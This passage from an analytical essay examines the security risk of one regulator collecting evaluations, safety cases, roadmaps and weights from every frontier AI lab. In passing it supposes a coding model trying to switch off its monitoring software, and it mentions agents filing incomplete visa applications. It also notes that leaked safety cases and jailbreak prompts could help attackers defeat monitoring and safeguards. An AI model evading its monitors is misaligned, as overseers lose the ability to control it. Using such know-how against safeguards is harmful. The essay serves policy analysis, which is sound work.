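# Aggregation risk when one regulator holds information from every frontier AI lab

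## What do governments now collect from frontier AI labs?

Frontier AI labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union have begun to check these labs from outside, mostly by testing their models. An overseer is any body that does such checking, and a regulator is an overseer with legal powers. An overseer that sees every lab can compare them and notice things that no single lab knows. It is also a better target than any one lab, because a spy who breaks into an overseer with documents from all of them may get the whole industry's secrets. Aggregation risk is the added harm that becomes possible when information from many sources is in one place. Its size depends first on what overseers hold, which at the end of 2026 is much less than the phrase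 "government oversight of AI" might suggest.

### What there is to collect

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. For example, a tester might have a model try to break into a mock company network and record how far it gets. A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing a model, or stops the model from acting outside its permissions. One example is a filter that blocks requests for help making a nerve agent.

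A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. For example, a lab that wants to let a coding model work overnight on the lab's servers might argue that the model cannot switch off the monitoring software, describe trials in which the model tried and failed, and explain what the night staff would do if it succeeded. Safety cases tend to disclose weak points, because omitting them would make the argument unconvincing.

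Roadmaps are more like ordinary trade secrets. A roadmap is a lab's confidential plan for future models, training runs, computing power and release dates. For example, it might include a training run starting in March at a particular data centre, with the finished model on sale by autumn.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model, can run it on their own hardware, without the filters Anthropic places around it and without having paid to train it.

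An overseer can test a model without holding its weights. The lab keeps the weights on its own servers and opens a connection through which the overseer's staff send prompts and record the answers. The overseer loses access when the lab closes the connection. Someone who later broke into the overseer's systems could steal sensitive documents, such as test scores, prompts that got past a safeguard, and letters to and from the lab, many of them written by the overseer itself, but not the model. If the overseer has a copy of the weights, it can keep running the model after the lab stops cooperating, and a thief who takes the copy has the model. Much of the argument over central oversight depends on which of these arrangements people have in mind, and official texts often use the word "access" without specifying which arrangement applies.

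### Who receives what

The table sets out the main overseers. "File" here means the set of confidential documents that one lab gives to an overseer.

| Overseer | What it receives | From which labs | By law or by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Access to models, some before release and some with reduced safeguards | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Agreement |
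| NSA (US intelligence agency) | Results of classified tests of cyber capability; a role in the federal scheme for early access to models | Labs that volunteer | Agreement, under Executive Order 14409 |
| AISI (UK) | Access to models for testing | Labs that agree to it | Agreement |
| EU AI Office | Answers to requests about security practices | Labs that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Law (the EU's AI Act) |
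| California's emergency services office | Reports on catastrophic risks and serious incidents | Large frontier developers | Law (SB 53) |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the widest reach of the American bodies. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Labs also supply versions with reduced safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model can write an exploit if it refuses to try. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

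All of this is voluntary. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, and that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. The article counts the five companies as every major American frontier lab, which slightly overstates the coverage because Meta also trains large models and is not among them. No Chinese lab is among them either, and "every lab" in the American debate usually means only those within the US government's reach.

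Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in assessing AI models. The NSA gathers signals intelligence and protects government networks. The order requires agencies to build a classified set of standard tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models cross a threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers who join a voluntary framework can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. It also states that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory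 licence.

The order does not mention weights. It refers to "access", which a lab could provide through a connection to its own servers. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, still expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it also warns that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers, though it does not estimate how likely that is. The service is raising this concern about a voluntary scheme, before Congress has passed any law requiring labs to hand over their models.

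The same order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones found, and get patches out in a sensible order. Part of the worry concerns this separate store of information, because until the flaws are patched, the clearinghouse would have a list of confirmed flaws in software that people are still using. These are mostly other companies' secrets, and a thief would want them because they could be used to break into systems.

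Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that labs agree to show it and cannot compel a lab that refuses. The EU AI Office has stronger legal authority because it is part of the European Commission, which can demand documentation from providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In August 2026, the office sent labs requests about their security practices. A full answer describes how a lab guards its weights, so it is more sensitive than many test reports.

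California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires advanced AI companies to report catastrophic risks to the state's emergency services office (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Unlike SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, SB 53 has no section on third-party audits. California therefore receives the labs' own accounts of their risks without an independent auditor's working papers. This leaves somewhat less sensitive material for a thief to steal, but it also means the state gets no independent check on what the labs report.

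As of December 2026, no public source shows that any one body holds evaluation results, safety cases, roadmaps and weights from every lab. CAISI deals with the most labs, but published accounts of its agreements describe testing and joint research and don't mention labs handing over weights or plans. The lack of public evidence is a weaker sign than usual that no such body exists, because the NSA's tests are classified and, by September 2026, the White House had shared only high-level details of its voluntary framework, and only with a handful of companies, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

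### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The newest federal arrangement leaves most of the information with the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, as Hindustan Times explained in *Self-policing, internal checks*, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

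Under the accord, each company monitors its models during development and use for cyber, biological, chemical and other dangers. An internal team verifies that the monitoring works. Outside auditors or evaluators then assess the same controls, and both groups report to an independent committee of the company's board, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. None of these steps involves reporting to the government, though the signatories acknowledged that the measures might one day become law.

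An audit firm has to see a lab's controls in detail to check them properly, so it will build up something close to the file that a regulator would want. If two labs hire the same firm, it will hold such a file on each of them without any public decision to collect that information in one place.

On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. SpaceX, xAI's owner, attended alongside the other five. According to a White House statement carried by the broadcaster CNA, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by the same day a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to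 review compliance, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

Trump established the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. It coordinates the administration's AI strategy and has until 1 February 2027 to make recommendations on oversight. So far it is an advisory body and does not hold lab documents. Its recommendations could change that. In October, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the force was considering mandatory incident reports.

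Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. He wants a timely reporting process that lets companies and agencies spot harms and coordinate their responses, and he has asked for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the companies. A report explaining how an agent got around a lab's controls, filed before the lab has repaired them, would be far more useful to an attacker than one about visa applications. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so reports to his office would go to the same part of government that already runs the classified tests.

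### Proposals for a central store

Among the federal bills, the one closest to a single central store is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part, and would have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the programme needed. The bill lists what that may include:

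- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the "interface engine or other implementation" of the system
- detailed information about its training and architecture

No one could deploy such a system commercially without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies, and give each company a formal report of the results. It would also send Congress a yearly plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

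This would clearly give the department possession of the material, whereas "access" would be ambiguous. If the department used the power fully, it would have the code, training data and weights of every large American model, which is more than a spy could get from any of the overseers in the table. But developers must hand over material only "on request", so the secretary could choose to ask for everything or just for a connection and a few documents. The bill sets no rules for guarding what the department receives. Its list doesn't include roadmaps or safety cases, though "other aspects" of a system might cover a safety case. The secretary could perhaps argue for seeing some plans early, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who has taken steps to start a training run. However, the bill defines the systems themselves by computing power already used.

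The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is easy to confuse with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which a senator blocked on 29 September 2026, exactly a year after the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was introduced. The names are nearly the same, and Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill that month, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the blocked bill with two fellow Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). On the same day, Everett and Gold reported in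 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that wider talks between the parties had also stalled.

Another Warner bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would come close to creating a central store in a different way. Every provider of a frontier model would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model at least 21 days before release, without waiting for a request. This would include the weights, configuration files and software needed to run it. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day, far lower than Hawley and Blumenthal's, and a company would get seven days' notice to withdraw the model and correct the violation.

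It is less clear whether the NSA would keep a copy. A lab might argue that it had given "access" to the weights by letting NSA staff work with them on the lab's own machines, and the agency might disagree. The bill would also open a secure test-bed at the NSA, where operators of critical infrastructure, their software suppliers and other federal agencies could try models before release. More people could then use each unreleased model, even if none of them could take a copy. Warner's version would make the handover more certain, but it would not require labs to share anything about training data or future plans. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill remains closer to a full collection, because it could give one department both the model and the knowledge of how to make it.

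A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would divide information about the labs between the government and independent assessors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four cosponsors. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies' practices, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", as the radio station WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also create a public registry of large developers that discloses who owns them, and set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The Commerce Department would learn quickly that something had gone wrong at a lab, but much of the detailed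 evidence about how that lab works would presumably stay with whichever assessor had examined it.

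## When is a collection more sensitive than its parts?

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the evidence about labs with separate assessors. This separation is worthwhile only if holding the evidence together does extra harm. People use "aggregation" for at least four different harms, and a precaution against one may do nothing to prevent another.

### Four effects, and what a total gives away

Suppose that three jewellers have shops on the same street.

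The compilation effect occurs when items together reveal a fact that none of them reveals alone. Suppose the three jewellers on a street each display in their window the name of the engineer who services their alarm, and the name is the same in each. Someone who reads all three windows learns that one engineer knows how to switch off every alarm on the street. The reader needs no prior knowledge to learn this, the names are still in three separate places, and nobody has made extra copies.

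In the mosaic effect, an adversary combines a newly obtained item with what it already knows and learns more than the item contains. Suppose a burglar finds a receipt showing which safe one of the jewellers bought. The receipt would be useless to most people, but he used to work for the manufacturer and knows that the lock on that model has a fault. He has only one item, so he hasn't compiled anything. He combined it with his own knowledge, which neither the jeweller nor the police could have seen.

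Concentration means that many items sit in one place, so one break-in takes them all. The three jewellers might each leave their only written record of their safe's combination in the same drawer at the police station. A thief who reads the three combinations together learns nothing more than he would by reading each separately, but he has to force only one drawer instead of three offices.

Duplicating an item gives a thief a second place to steal it. If one jeweller gives the police a copy of the combination to its safe, a thief can steal the combination from either of them, even if the police hold nothing else.

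An overseer creates both concentration and duplication just by storing copies of documents from every lab. A compilation effect also depends on what the documents contain, and a mosaic effect depends on what a thief already knows. Concentration can make a theft much worse even if the documents reveal no more together than they do separately.

Totals cause a related problem, inference, because anyone who knows a total and all but one of the figures in it can find the last by subtraction. If the jewellers' trade association publishes the street's yearly takings as £900,000, and two of the three shops publish theirs as £300,000 and £250,000, the third shop took £350,000. Even if no shop published its takings, two could share theirs privately and work out the third's. If only the £300,000 were public, a reader would still know that neither of the other shops took more than £600,000. Similarly,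 an overseer that published the average score of five labs would reveal the fifth lab's score if the other four had announced theirs.

Individual figures can also reveal a secret total. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons programme, warned that one production or shipping record might cover too little material to matter, but enough of them together would reveal a significant total. Its remedy was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

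### The American rule on compilations

The US government addresses the compilation effect in its rules for classifying information whose disclosure could damage national security. Under Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials can classify a set of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. The rule carried over from an earlier order, Executive Order 13292.

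Executive Order 13526 still governed classification in January 2025, according to *Exemption 1*, a Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press guide to the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for classified records. The government relied on that exemption again in October 2026, which it can do only under an executive order on classification.

The jewellers' alarm engineer would satisfy only half of the rule. No single window shows that he services all three alarms, but a burglary isn't a matter of national security. The drawer of combinations would fail completely because the combinations are unrelated. An official who wants to classify a set of lab files under section 1.7(e) therefore has to identify something the files reveal together, and can't rely only on the fact that a thief could take them all at once.

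The rule is permissive, and officials disagree about how often to use it. In July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions telling Navy officials to consider compilation when they updated their classification guides, because the Navy's networks held so much data. The Federation of American Scientists thought the policy could easily be misused, because classifying a compilation is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

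### Quist's objection

The most detailed case against classifying compilations, Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), is older than the current order. Quist wrote it as a classification officer at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. He defines a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing material from many sources in one document. A clerk can make some compilations, such as a table of road distances between cities, but others, such as a scientific review, need an expert to choose the material or comment on it. Quist sets aside what he calls association, where an ordinary item becomes secret because of its connection with something else. For example, a common metal part might become secret when a document shows that it belongs to a secret weapon.

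Quist's argument about clerical compilations starts from the "keystone principle", an Energy Department rule that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. He compares classified information to a jigsaw. If the finished picture is secret, at least one piece must be secret too, or anyone could collect the pieces and assemble it. So if every piece is unclassified, the whole must be as well. When a compilation of unclassified items reveals a secret, he concludes that someone wrongly left one of the items unclassified, and that it should now be classified.

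He also makes the practical objection that an adversary can get hold of unclassified items and make the same compilation. Classifying the government's version then costs money without protecting anything, and makes the classification system less credible. His example is a list of unclassified titles of defence research projects, which officials had sometimes classified because the titles together showed trends in secret research. Quist argues that if the trends are secret, officials should have classified the individual titles.

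Quist included a puzzle about when to classify a compilation when he reissued *Classification of Compilations of Information* as a chapter of a longer work. If the location of one missile silo were unclassified but the locations of all 500 were classified, officials would have no obvious way to decide about a list of 23, or of 499. He also cites a Defense Department committee that in 1956 called the classification of such compilations an attempt "to do the impossible".

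Quist considers one possible exception, where a government classifies a compilation just to make an adversary repeat the work. Manhattan Project officials used 15 person-years of effort as a guideline when deciding what scientific information to declassify. Quist rejects the exception because scientific work takes expertise and a clerical compilation doesn't. His argument is probably stronger now than in 1991, because software can do much of the gathering that clerks did by hand. The Navy's instructions drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the growth in stored data.

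The least convincing step is some arithmetic. Quist gives an unclassified item a damage score of zero, and says that the scores of any number of such items still add up to zero. This assumes that the damage from a collection is the sum of the damage from its parts, which is what anyone worried about the compilation effect denies. If D is the damage an adversary could do with certain items, then for two items *a* and *b* there are three possibilities:

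- D(*a* and *b*) > D(*a*) + D(*b*), where the items reveal or enable something new together.
- D(*a* and *b*) = D(*a*) + D(*b*), where a thief gets two separate secrets and nothing more.
- D(*a* and *b*) < D(*a*) + D(*b*), where the items overlap. Quist's own example is a list of 100 codes for the same computer system, which is worth little more to a thief than one code.

Quist's reply is that officials should judge each item as if the reader were an expert who knows all the related unclassified information. If *a* is already public and *b* would complete a secret, then *b* shouldn't score zero. This works well when someone decides about the items one after another and can see what is already public, but less well when five companies each decide what to write down without knowing what the others have written.

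He also considers collections of already classified items. On a scale where a Confidential item scores 1, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000, a collection of 100 different Confidential items would deserve the label Secret. Quist finds this sound in theory but probably unworkable. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could pick up one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then hold Secret information without permission. The sum is still a good guide to how closely to guard a collection, whatever labels its documents carry, and it measures concentration, which section 1.7(e) does not cover.

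The objection that an adversary can make the same compilation is weaker for an AI regulator than for a list of published titles, because labs don't publish their roadmaps and a spy who wanted five of them would have to steal from five companies. But classification would still offer limited protection. Under the order in force when Quist wrote, the government could classify only information that it owned, produced or controlled. A rule of that kind could cover the regulator's set of documents and the comparisons its staff make, but it wouldn't help the five labs guard their originals.

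### A regulator's study of the power grid

In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between US states. The study reportedly found that saboteurs could black out the country from coast to coast by knocking out nine of its roughly 55,000 substations on a hot summer day. The newspaper did not name the nine. The Energy Department's Inspector General concluded that year that the commission's staff should have classified at least one presentation about the grid when they created it.

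A utility knows how much power its own substation carries and what would happen nearby if it failed. The sensitive finding was which simultaneous failures would bring down the whole grid, and no single utility's records contain this information. The finding seems to meet both conditions of section 1.7(e), because it is a relationship between the items and an enemy could do great damage with it.

Quist would reach the same result for a different reason. The commission's engineers worked out how the substations affect one another rather than just organizing utility records, so their study was an expert analysis that officials could classify in its own right. Quist also quotes Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that compilations of unclassified information are generally unclassified, with an exception for those that represent an official evaluation. The exception fits the substation study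 because the engineers had already checked their list of targets, while an attacker who compiled one alone would have to wonder whether it was right.

The study is a better example of aggregation risk than a collection of company documents would be. It was the most dangerous document, and because the regulator wrote it, it would still have leaked even if every utility had guarded its own data perfectly. Quist's practical objection still limits what secrecy can achieve, since an adversary with good grid data and the right software could do a similar calculation. How much secrecy helps depends on how hard those data are to get.

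### How the mosaic argument spread

The mosaic argument comes up mostly in lawsuits over government records. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which may withhold them only under one of the law's exemptions. An agency making the argument accepts that a record looks harmless but claims that a foreign intelligence service could combine it with others.

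Judges were already sympathetic in the 1970s to the idea that a collection can be more sensitive than its parts. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court reasoned that something trivial to the uninformed "may appear of great moment" to a person with a broad view. Another court, in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), compared modern intelligence gathering to building a mosaic.

The Supreme Court gave the idea more authority in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). It let the CIA's director withhold names of researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The court allowed this to protect intelligence sources, partly because a foreign service might combine a seemingly unimportant detail with other information. It also reasoned that the director, unlike judges, knows the whole picture, which is still the government's main answer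 to critics.

The government used the argument more often after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted it as a reason to withhold information about hundreds of people detained after the attacks. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, another appeals court let the government close immigration hearings to the press and public. It reasoned that evidence at a hearing could help terrorists avoid detection, and that gaps in the evidence could show them what investigators had not yet found. By that reasoning, it is hard to see what an open hearing could safely include. A third appeals court rejected the argument in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), partly because the court could see no limit to it.

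David Pozen, a legal scholar, made a similar criticism in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted the mosaic theory as basically valid but argued that agencies were applying it in ways nobody could falsify. To show that a record would not complete a mosaic, the person requesting it would have to know what every adversary already has. The agency usually can't prove its side either, but it doesn't have to if the judge defers to it.

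In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) distinguishes between using the theory to describe information and using it to justify government action. Hardly anyone disputes that small pieces of information become more useful when combined. The controversy is over the government using this to justify withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep private.

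Judges see only part of the relevant information, as the government says, and *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) shows how little an agency may have to prove as a result. A reporter asked for readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation treated one unit's ratings as unclassified, and the trial judge pointed out that different people could request them one at a time. The Army answered that it would have noticed such requests and refused them. It had also changed the regulation right after first turning the reporter down, so that a single unit's ratings became Confidential. The appeals court deferred to the Army. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist finds the generals' sworn statements unpersuasive because readers could have worked out the Army's strength from the individual ratings.

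Five years later, in a case brought by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, an appeals court accepted the compilation theory but sent the case back. It asked whether a significant number of the entries in the Defense Department's classified bulletins also appeared in a catalogue in public libraries. That question is more useful because a judge can answer it without knowing what is in a foreign spy's private notes.

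Civil liberties lawyers have also used the theory against the government. If small pieces of information about a person combine into a detailed picture, as Just Security argues, then an agency that collects phone records in bulk intrudes on privacy even if each record reveals little. By the same reasoning, an overseer that refuses to publish documents because they would be dangerous together has admitted that its own collection of them is worth stealing.

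### Secrecy about AI testing in 2026

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a report by a *Wall Street Journal* journalist in *Hindustan Times*. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the move as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. The report mentions no claim that the assessments were dangerous in combination.

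Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still wasn't publishing, had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Officials could have argued that the assessments are more sensitive together than separately, because a series based on the same tests might let a foreign service rank the labs' safeguards, or work out which tests CAISI relies on and what they miss. That might justify leaving some results out of some reports. It would be a much weaker reason for stopping every report, because CAISI has also assessed models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its weights. Any foreign service can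 test those models itself, so Quist's objection applies to them almost exactly. Halting publication also doesn't make the centre a less attractive target, because it still holds the results.

The other dispute is over the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The White House finished it at the start of August but still hadn't published it by 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued four federal bodies to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no outside oversight.

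At first the government did not claim that the framework was secret. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the framework was unclassified and only parts of the process, notably the standard tests, were secret.

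By the end of October the government's position had changed. It declined to produce key documents despite having reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site, describes the government's letter and index of records in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). By its account, officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all in full. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, for which they now claimed the exemption for classified information and two other exemptions. If the framework really was unclassified in September, someone classified it later, and the grounds Bot Mutiny describes do not explain the change.

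A seven-page set of rules is a single document, so it is a poor candidate for an aggregation argument. The records that come closest are 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a covered model before its release. One message might name a few companies, but together the messages could show where unreleased models are in use, and some of the partners may be easier to break into than the labs. The government could have argued this, but its stated justification is that the names come from confidential customer lists, which would apply equally to a single message. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claims.

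### What an official should have to show

An official who invokes aggregation should have to say which effect is involved. If the worry is that a thief could take everything at once, the remedy is better security or fewer copies, and refusing to publish a report doesn't reduce that risk. If the claim is about compilation, the official should have to identify a specific fact that the collection adds, such as "these messages show which companies have early access to every lab's models". If that fact is too sensitive to state in public, the official can give it to a judge in private. The official should then explain what damage an adversary could do with it and show that the individual items don't already reveal it.

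Claims about a mosaic are harder to assess because nobody has a list of what foreign services know. But the official can describe the kind of outside information an adversary would need to combine with the collection, and explain why the adversary probably has it. The judge can then ask, as the court did about the Defense Department's bulletins, how much of the supposed secret is already public. It should not be enough to say that an adversary might find the collection useful, because that is true of almost any document.

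The official should also have to show that releasing less would not solve the problem. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a court let the council withhold a dated, chronological list of its policy papers because foreign analysts could learn from the sequence how the president reacted to events. The court left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. The White House could publish its AI framework without the test thresholds, and give the number of trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them without the names. Before publishing any totals, someone would need to check that readers could not work out one lab's figure by subtraction.

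An agency that wins such a case should then have to tell the judge how it protects the collection and when it expects the collection to stop being dangerous. For example, a list of companies with early access to a model is sensitive while few people can use the model, but much less so once the model is on sale.

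## What would a spy learn from every lab's files that one lab's would not show?

How long lab documents stay dangerous depends on what they contain. A release date is useless to a spy once the model is on sale, but an account of how a lab guards its servers may be useful for years. Labs also publish some of this material in system cards, which they release with a model to describe how they tested it and what they found, so a thief gains only what the cards leave out.

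### What each kind of document is worth

Capability results are most valuable before a model is released. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should not by default share results for unreleased models with their foreign counterparts, because the results might leak to competitors. Leaked results could also lead a rival to pursue research it hadn't thought promising. For example, a rival that saw a sudden jump in one lab's score on long hacking tasks would learn that some new training method works, even if it couldn't tell which.

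With results from every lab, a thief could also see which lab leads. System cards don't show this well because each lab chooses its own tests and settings, whereas an overseer that runs the same tests on every model can compare the scores directly. The ranking loses most of its value once the models are released and anyone can test them, but the test methods stay useful for longer. Thurnherr points out that testers often need special techniques to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and that the same techniques could help people misuse later models.

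Records of safeguard tests may contain prompts that got past a lab's filters. A thief could use these prompts the same day, and they would work until the lab fixed the fault. In system cards, labs usually publish how often a safeguard failed but not the prompts that beat it. Records from every lab would also show whether one technique works on several models, which would suggest a fault that is hard to fix. They would show which model is easiest to misuse, and one model is enough for someone who wants help making a weapon.

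A thief who steals a lab's safety case learns which assumptions the lab is relying on. Suppose the lab that lets its coding model work overnight relies on staff to answer any alarm within ten minutes. An attacker who reads this knows roughly how long they have before anyone steps in. If all the labs' safety cases rely on the same kind of monitoring, an attacker who learns to defeat it at one lab may be able to defeat it at the others. A safety case stays useful to an attacker for as long as the lab relies on its argument, which could be through several models. A lab can publish the outline without the staffing levels and alarm settings, so the public version may not help an attacker much.

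Descriptions of security measures probably go out of date most slowly, because a lab replaces its models more often than its networks and buildings. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It warned that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't protect a lab against the others. A thief with a full description of a lab's security could see which of the 38 are still worth trying there.

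RAND also defined five levels of security for labs, and Google said in its model card for Gemini 2.5 that its security was in line with the second. Outsiders learn little more than this. Delaney and Acharya (2025) say in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that it is impossible to tell exactly which level each company has reached. A spy with every lab's security description could work out each lab's level and would know which lab is the least protected.

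Thurnherr would also keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at labs out of the international network, because they could expose weak points and make it easier to steal a model. The reports that American states require are much less revealing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want labs to report how they had isolated the model, how long they took to notice the breach, and what they will do to protect the system before restarting it. An overseer needs those details to judge whether the lab is safe, but all of them could also help someone steal a model.

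Once a lab repairs a flaw, its report on the flaw is no longer much use against that lab. But another lab may have the same flaw and not know it. A spy with every lab's incident reports and security descriptions could look for labs that haven't made the repair, and could see which lab takes longest to notice a break-in.

Roadmaps contain the information that goes out of date fastest. A rival with one lab's roadmap could bring its own release forward by a few weeks, while a spy with every lab's roadmap would know the order in which all the major releases will arrive. System cards reveal little about this because they describe finished models. Each release date loses its value once the model comes out, but a roadmap may also explain why the lab chose one research method over another, and that can stay useful for longer.

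### What only a comparison shows

Several labs may depend on the same supplier without knowing it. In April 2026, Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that hackers had breached Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The breach began with malicious code that a hacking group had planted in LiteLLM, widely used free software that connects programs to AI services. According to unconfirmed reports, the thieves may have obtained some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

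The names of these customers were public, so a thief could see the connection without anyone's files. But labs don't generally publish full lists of their suppliers, and a proper security description would have to cover every supplier that can reach the lab's systems. Anyone who compared five labs' descriptions could find a supplier that appears in all of them and see which lab gives it the most access.

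A thief could also learn something about research that none of the labs knows. Suppose five frontier labs, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Hazel, each give the overseer a roadmap that briefly explains why the lab gave up on a method meant to let a model keep learning after its release. Alder's lead researcher left halfway through. Birch had faulty chips, Cedar ran short of data, Elm found a bug too late, and Hazel blames a rushed schedule. Each reason seems ordinary by itself, but someone who read all five roadmaps would start to suspect that the method doesn't work.

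Say the thief starts out thinking that the method is as likely to work as not. Say also that a competent lab has a one in two chance of failing with a method that works, and always fails with one that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, if *n* labs have tried independently and failed, the probability that the method works is:

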